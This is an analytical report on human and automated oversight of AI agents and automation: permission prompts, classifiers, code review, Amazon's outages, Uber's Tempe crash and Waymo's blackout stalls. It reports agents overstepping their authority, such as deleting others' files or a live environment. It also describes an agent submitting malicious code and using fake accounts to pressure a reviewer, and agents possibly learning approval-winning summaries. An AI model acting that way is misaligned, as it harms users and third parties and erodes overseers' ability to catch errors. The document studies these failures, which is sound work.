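Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. The testers were not working on their own code, so they lost nothing if a command destroyed it. Developers protecting their own projects might check commands more carefully, though they might also be less careful than testers who know they are being watched. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either check blocked in this experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), a software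 developer who writes about AI, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people asked to approve every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he also points out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

People did much better in an independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task and only 5.9% of those the task required.

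Several differences probably helped these participants. Their prompts used plain language, they saw only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved suspicion. The 59.6% also reflects personal taste, not just how often they caught danger. For example, only 12% blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, so having fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful, although the session lasted only a few minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask"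 for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison with the third group is weaker because Yan assigned some later participants only to that group instead of at random.

### How people treat ordinary prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The figure proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 deserved refusal. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task before starting it. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, users who rarely refuse a command are evidently willing to say no when they can see what the agent intends to do overall.

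Many users had already removed some or all of the permission prompts that auto mode replaced. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Norman described this behaviour when he wrote about workers propping open locked doors.

Two independent surveys asked developers how they handle permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

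In the survey, 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and one interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete an entire drive. If people do this in practice, a 97% approval rate could still include careful decisions about the few risky requests. But testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that many people don't look closely enough.

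Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or using the internet. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. An agent can expose a password or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing that code later may not reveal the damage.

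Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported reviewing six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. These are associations among volunteers describing their own habits, so they don't show that awareness makes people careless, but they give little reason to expect warnings alone to help. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of an agent's changes were less likely to approve several of the most sensitive actions without close review, perhaps because the lists gave them something specific to check.

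### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions.

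The comparison favours auto mode, but Anthropic did not assign the modes at random. Cautious developers may switch to manual mode for their most dangerous work, which would make manual mode look worse than it is. The result also depends on how often the safety system flags each kind of session. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, and the unflagged sessions contained no serious harm, then serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto sessions, reversing the ranking. Anthropic does not report the flagging rates, so we cannot tell from its figures which mode caused less harm overall.

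The evidence for higher output has a similar weakness. Among customers on team and enterprise plans, those who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. But the adopters may be enthusiastic users who would have submitted more anyway, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their value. The saving in human attention is easier to believe. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

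False stops appear to be rare in ordinary work. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a task of 20 harmless steps has an 8% chance of at least one false stop, compared with 64% if the check wrongly stopped 5% of harmless actions. After most false stops, the agent makes one more attempt without taking any of the user's time. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a block. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats in that mode have at least one interruption.

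### When only the user knows what is allowed

The dangerous commands in the tester study were obviously dangerous, so catching them required attention more than inside knowledge. But many real accidents involve a command that would be fine on the user's own files and harmful on a colleague's.

Anthropic tested the earlier version of the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It missed 17%, or about nine actions, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

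Researchers outside Anthropic found much higher miss rates on requests they had deliberately left vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used 128 maintenance tasks that stated the goal clearly but not the permitted targets or the level of risk. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because its classifier does not review every kind of action. The classifier missed 70% of those it did review, and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were very different from normal use.

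In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, meaning only their own. The agent proposes deleting another person's files too, and the permission checker approves. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 unauthorised actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's Codex blocked 6 of 84 unauthorised actions, and Qwen Code blocked 7 of 35.

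The checkers had little chance of doing well. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, for example only the development files that belonged to one named person and one part of the software. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false stops fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% comes from a repeat of the original test, because the checker did not always give the same verdict on the same action.)

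The checkers had lacked information, so the extra sentence reduced both misses and false stops instead of trading one for the other. It helped the agents even more. When they redid the tasks with it, none of the three proposed an unauthorised action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. Few safeguards increase useful work, but Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, and users in a hurry would write less complete ones.

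| Test | Who checked | Harmful or unauthorised actions stopped | Harmless or authorised actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | Paid testers | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | Auto mode | 89% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, actions from real sessions | Auto mode, earlier version | 83% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | Auto mode, reviewed actions only | 30% | 32% |
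| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | Auto mode | 46% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, permitted scope stated | Auto mode | 92% | 2% |
| Yan, everyday tasks | People approving every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The classifier's independence also has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel job 4127, the command contains only the number, and the job's owner may appear only in an earlier search result that the classifier is not shown. Yang and colleagues tested this with nine models, using the same procedure for each. Even when the permitted scope was stated, the models missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations without the tools' output and 4% with it. Anthropic, however, found that its classifier did worse on its own test of overstepping when it was also given the tools' output and the agent's messages. The best choice may depend on whether commands with unclear targets or persuasive and hostile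 text are the greater danger.

### What people are still needed for

The strongest reason to keep asking users for permission is that they know what they meant. A user who sees that four of twelve files belong to a colleague can immediately answer a question that the classifier can only guess at. A person is also a different kind of checker from the agent, whereas in Claude Code the agent and the classifier are both Claude models and may share blind spots.

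Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that nobody can list in advance all the ways a flexible agent might go wrong, so someone has to supervise it while it works. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But they write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervision as companies now arrange it wears down the people who do it.

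They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user starts approving by habit. Because the agent does the work, they say, the user also gradually loses the skill and detailed knowledge needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They add that if developers then train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval, which makes careful review even rarer.

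Auto mode has a version of Bainbridge's problem. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code prompts the user, who may have been away for hours and then has to work out what the agent was doing.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the first step, but the experiment covered a single session, so it can't establish whether people lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the training loop could happen but have not measured it. They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent's action takes effect. Some users do seem to be adapting. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but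 also interrupt the agent more often. In their own survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers could write down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related actions together instead of one command at a time. Organisations could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and require breaks. Grouping has some indirect support, since users reject plans far more often than single commands. Breaks can help only to a limited extent, since even fresh testers catch only 17%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

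Although their titles suggest more disagreement, Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic both want to save human attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. Vorwerck also describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who reads every comment Claude drafts on a colleague's code before it goes out. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

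Whether permission prompts are worth the time depends on the stakes, as a rough calculation shows. In Anthropic's experiment, for every 176 dangerous commands, people caught one that auto mode missed. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes eight seconds to answer, about the average in Yan's experiment, catching one more dangerous command takes about 390 hours, or $23,000 at $60 an hour. Few mistakes in a test folder cost that much, though the loss of a customer database might.

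The time and money needed to catch each dangerous action that auto mode misses depend on how attentive the reviewer is and which actions the reviewer sees. A person who caught 60% of those actions would need about 34 hours, or $2,000, for each one caught. If that person reviewed only work in which one action in 20 was dangerous, the time would fall to about 40 minutes. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools they could use to do serious harm.

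## Senior sign-off on software changes: Amazon's outages of 2026

A permission prompt delays one command by one agent. Most software companies also check a finished change before it goes live and can affect every customer at once. Amazon tightened this check for its retail website in March 2026, after a series of outages. Journalists obtained internal documents describing the failures and the new rules.

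### The outages

On 2 March, Amazon customers who added items to their carts saw the wrong delivery times. The Times of India's *Amazon orders 90-day reset, here’s what the new policy means for engineers*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, puts the loss at nearly 120,000 orders. Documents listed Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as one of the main contributors. Three days later, Amazon's orders in North America fell by 99%, a loss of an estimated 6.3 million orders. The website and app were down for nearly six hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

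The second outage accounts for 98% of the orders lost in the two outages. It began when someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process that Amazon already had.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce technology, found similar weaknesses in other incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that some teams had no rule requiring two people to authorise a change, or had bypassed it. Some faulty updates spread widely because the systems that distribute them had no suitable safeguards. Others corrupted data, which took hours to repair.

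### What Amazon required

Treadwell told staff on 10 March that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for 90 days. The rules covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers and had suffered several incidents that disrupted orders. Engineers had to have two people review each change, record it in Modeled Change Management, an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Directors and vice-presidents who owned these systems had to audit how their organisations changed live software.

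Accounts differ on whether Amazon also required senior sign-off. The Financial Times saw a briefing note in which Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The documented rules apply to any change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

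An extra reviewer for these systems could pay for itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose engineers make 20 changes a week to each of the 335 systems, and one more review takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour. Over 13 weeks, the reviews would take about 22,000 hours and cost $2.2 million. If each of the 6.3 million lost orders cost Amazon $1 in profit, the reviews would break even if they had a 35% chance of preventing one such outage. This calculation leaves out the value lost by delaying useful changes, which could easily exceed the reviewers' pay.

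The 90 days ended in early June, and Amazon has not published an outcome. There are no public figures for the outages that followed, the faulty changes that reviewers caught or the work that the rules delayed. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents a revised guideline for Amazon's engineers that stresses results over the choice of tools. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a team in Amazon's cloud division took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Neither of these later announcements shows whether the retail systems became more reliable.

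### How far AI was to blame

The briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of the trend of incidents and mentioned new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

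Amazon has said publicly that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI, because its systems should have contained the engineer's mistake.

Both accounts could be accurate. An assistant that gives an engineer wrong instructions can contribute to an outage without writing any of the code, and better safeguards would still limit the damage. AI could also have contributed without appearing in any single incident report. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage and engineers start making twice as many changes, outages double even though each change is as safe as before.

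Testing these explanations would require the numbers of AI-assisted and other changes, and the failure rate of each. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon stood by its earlier statement that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but that it provided no data outsiders could analyse. Job cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents because of layoffs, a claim Amazon disputes.

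An earlier outage in Amazon's cloud division had a clearer link to an AI agent. In December 2025, engineers let the coding tool Kiro make changes to a system, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Customers lost the use of a cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon attributes the outage to misconfigured access controls, which it says could happen with any tool, and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) also holds the engineers responsible for letting the agent run without guardrails, but adds that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect until it has happened to them.

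A second reviewer might well have questioned a plan to delete a live environment. Review might have helped less with the outdated wiki, because a reviewer who consulted the same page could have approved the same mistake.

### What surveys of software teams found about approval

DORA, a research programme now part of Google, has surveyed software professionals about such practices for more than a decade. It measures how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly the team recovers from a failure, and what share of releases cause a failure that needs repair (the change failure rate).

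In *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on the early surveys, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim compared ways of approving changes. Teams that needed approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered more slowly, and their change failure rates were no lower. Teams that relied on peer review, or had no approval process, performed better overall.

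DORA's 2019 report, which had about 1,000 respondents, again found no evidence that a more formal approval process went with fewer failed changes. Organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. The report suggested that a slow process leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail. If each change has an independent 2% chance of containing a serious fault, a release of 20 changes has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and engineers then have to search all 20 for the cause.

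The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval than it looks. DORA sorted teams into performance groups partly by speed, so a process that delays releases pushes a team towards the bottom group even if it doesn't affect reliability. The finding on failure rates avoids this problem, but it relies on respondents' estimates of their own teams' results. Organisations that have already had bad outages may also be more likely to add approval boards, so approval could reduce failures and still show no correlation with them. A survey of ordinary failure rates reveals little about very rare disasters, which are often the reason for having a board.

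The findings are stronger evidence against some of Amazon's rules than against others. One rule, review by two colleagues who know the system, is close to what DORA recommends. The senior sign-off that the Financial Times reported would resemble external approval if the senior engineer worked outside the team and had dozens of other changes to approve.

DORA's newer surveys also cover AI. Its 2024 report associated greater AI use with slightly slower delivery and less stable software. The 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 respondents, associated AI use with faster delivery but still with more instability. The report describes AI as an amplifier that helps well-run organisations most and worsens existing weaknesses in others. These results are also correlations in self-reported data.

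### Small changes, staged release and rollback

DORA's researchers favour checks built into everyday work. A developer makes a small change, a colleague on the team reviews it, and automatic tests run within minutes. The company then releases the change to a small share of users or servers and compares their errors and orders with those of the rest. If the results look normal, the company extends the release to more users in stages; otherwise, the system restores the previous version (a rollback).

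A staged release deliberately delays full deployment so that the change can be monitored on real traffic. Monitoring measures what the code does, which a reviewer can only predict, so the two checks have different weaknesses. Combining them is therefore more useful than adding a second reviewer who reasons much like the first.

In the 5 March outage, Amazon lost roughly 6.3 million orders in six hours, or about a million an hour. If the faulty change had first reached only 1% of customers, and monitoring had triggered a rollback after 15 minutes, Amazon would have lost about 2,600 orders. Waiting another hour before each wider stage would have delayed a good change by less than a day.

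Staged release works best for faults that are obvious and easy to undo. If customers place a million orders an hour, a release to 1% of them affects about 10,000 orders an hour. A fault that spoils one order in 10,000 would then appear about once an hour and could easily escape notice. Restoring the old code also doesn't restore data that the new code has corrupted, a problem Amazon had in several of its incidents. Some changes are hard to stage, including changes to the systems that control releases. And staged release, like an approval gate, protects only against faults in changes that go through it.

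### A company that doubled its output

Amazon published no before-and-after figures, but another company gave researchers its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of doubling pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

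The company reached its target in the tenth month. Comparing developers before and after they started using AI, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. They could not tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused, because it reached all developers at once.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
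| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of pull requests that received no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without one rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11%).

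Although the company lost much of its human review, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones, usually because the earlier ones caused trouble) fell slightly. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, one would expect reverts to have jumped. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults instead, or the new code may have contained fewer of them. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the switch to automated review affected everyone at about the same time.

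Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays flat, the total number of reverts rises as a company makes more changes. With three times as many changes, its customers experience about three times as many failures. He et al. estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts.

Counting reverts also misses many kinds of damage. Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, though He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code, which is mildly reassuring. But undiscovered faults lead to neither fixes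 nor reverts, and neither does working code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. A revert count also doesn't measure severity, so the change that lost Amazon 6.3 million orders would count the same as one that misplaced a button.

He and his colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that slower or rarer harm is possible. They expect few companies to match these gains, since this one had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. They recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes can go live without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

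### When a human reviewer matters most

The strongest recent case for human review comes from a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. An AI agent submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer stopped the contribution, and the institute reported that no harm resulted.

Tests and staged release would have been a weaker defence here. An attacker can write code that passes every test and behaves normally while someone is watching, and a rollback cannot recover a password that the code has already stolen. The agent's judgement did not prevent the attack either, so someone outside the agent had to refuse the code. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

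The fake accounts were an attempt to corrupt the review. One agent controlled them all and used them to urge a maintainer to accept a change, so that its request would look like several independent opinions. A project that let a majority of commenters decide would have been easier to deceive than one that required approval from a known person.

One refusal doesn't show how often reviewers catch such code. Paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and a maintainer who had accepted this contribution might never have discovered the problem. The reviewer also had an easier decision than a colleague at Amazon would, because the code came from a stranger, which made suspicion natural, and refusing it didn't make anyone miss a deadline.

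Reviewers of open-source projects may find it harder to be this careful in future. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing far fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024, even on changes with no trace of AI. The rate for those changes was 46% of the early-2024 rate for all changes, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was 36%.

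## Self-driving cars that waited: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2025

A self-driving car has to either keep moving or stand in the road while somebody checks what it should do, whereas an open-source maintainer can leave a suspicious change unmerged for a week and the software still works as before. In 2018, software in an Uber test car delayed braking for one second, just before the car hit and killed a pedestrian. In 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco to wait for human confirmation, and the streets around them jammed.

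### Tempe: 4.4 seconds of wrong predictions

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with one Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before.

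| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
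| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its past movement. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It also did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for pedestrians, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing that.

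These errors used up more time than the pause that followed. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 47 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. If the software had predicted her path correctly then, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's braking limits.

### The one-second hold on braking

Uber's software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration of gravity. A situation also counted if the deceleration had to build up faster than 5 m/s³, a rate that reaches 7 m/s² in 1.4 seconds. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. This delay, called action suppression, was meant to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It also gave the operator time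 to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked hard only when braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

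By a rough calculation, if the car had braked fully from the start of that second, it would have reached the point of impact at about 18 mph, with roughly a fifth of the energy it actually had there. When the hold began, it was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), about 22 metres from that point. Braking at a constant rate a over a distance d reduces a speed v to √(v² − 2ad), so full braking at 7 m/s² gives √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or 8.0 m/s. The car would also have arrived 0.4 seconds later, giving the woman time to walk another half metre or so.

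But Uber's other limit would have prevented such braking. If deceleration had built up from zero at 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit at the time) | 35 mph |
| Building up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash) | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |

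The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn. If the braking had added to that deceleration, the 35 mph figure would fall to about 31. The 7 m/s² limit on braking also mattered. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which in theory would have stopped it a metre short of her, though a tenth of a second's delay in braking would have used up that margin.

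Removing the pause alone might have changed very little. The software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent, so the alert and the gradual slowdown would only have started a second earlier. The pause was dangerous in combination with the slow build-up and the rule against braking to soften a crash.

The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre can be reasonable while a system is in development and prone to false alarms. Sudden braking can also be dangerous. Another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, though the NTSB does not say whether false alarms contributed.

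Uber later removed the pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also changed the software and sharply lowered its top test speed, to 25 mph. We therefore can't tell from this result how many false stops the pause had prevented before the crash.

### The backups that Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. This is a small example of Perrow's interactive complexity, in which a backup interferes with the system it is supposed to protect.

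Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to get past, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car that hit her was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to protect pedestrians. However, when a British research centre repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

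In the simulation, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of its advantage must therefore have come from braking hard without waiting. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands took priority, so the two systems could run together.

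That left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash.

The agency named her distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for relying on her. Research in several industries has found that people are poor at monitoring automation and miss more of its failures when failures are rare. This operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

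Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. Two operators might have relied on each other, as Sagan argued about guards, but with a colleague in the car, an operator would have found it much harder to watch television.

Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In reviews between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

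### San Francisco: waiting for a human answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer.

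Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, that the cars had no notable trouble with unlit traffic signals in the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose far above their usual level, so replies slowed and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in areas where power had returned.

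During the outage, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three quarters of the crossings without one. So the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but the minority that waited added to the congestion.

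### Why the wait grew so quickly

Suppose that one remote worker needs an average of 30 seconds to answer a request, that answering times vary, and that requests arrive at random moments. If the worker is busy for a fraction u of the time, the standard formula for the average wait before the worker turns to a request is

30 seconds × u / (1 − u).

At 50% use the wait is 30 seconds, and at 90% it is four and a half minutes. Requests sometimes arrive in bunches by chance, and a worker who is nearly always busy has little time to catch up. Several workers who share a queue do much better, because whoever is free takes the next request, but the wait still rises steeply as they approach capacity.

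| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, one worker | Average wait, ten workers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Under 1 second |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |

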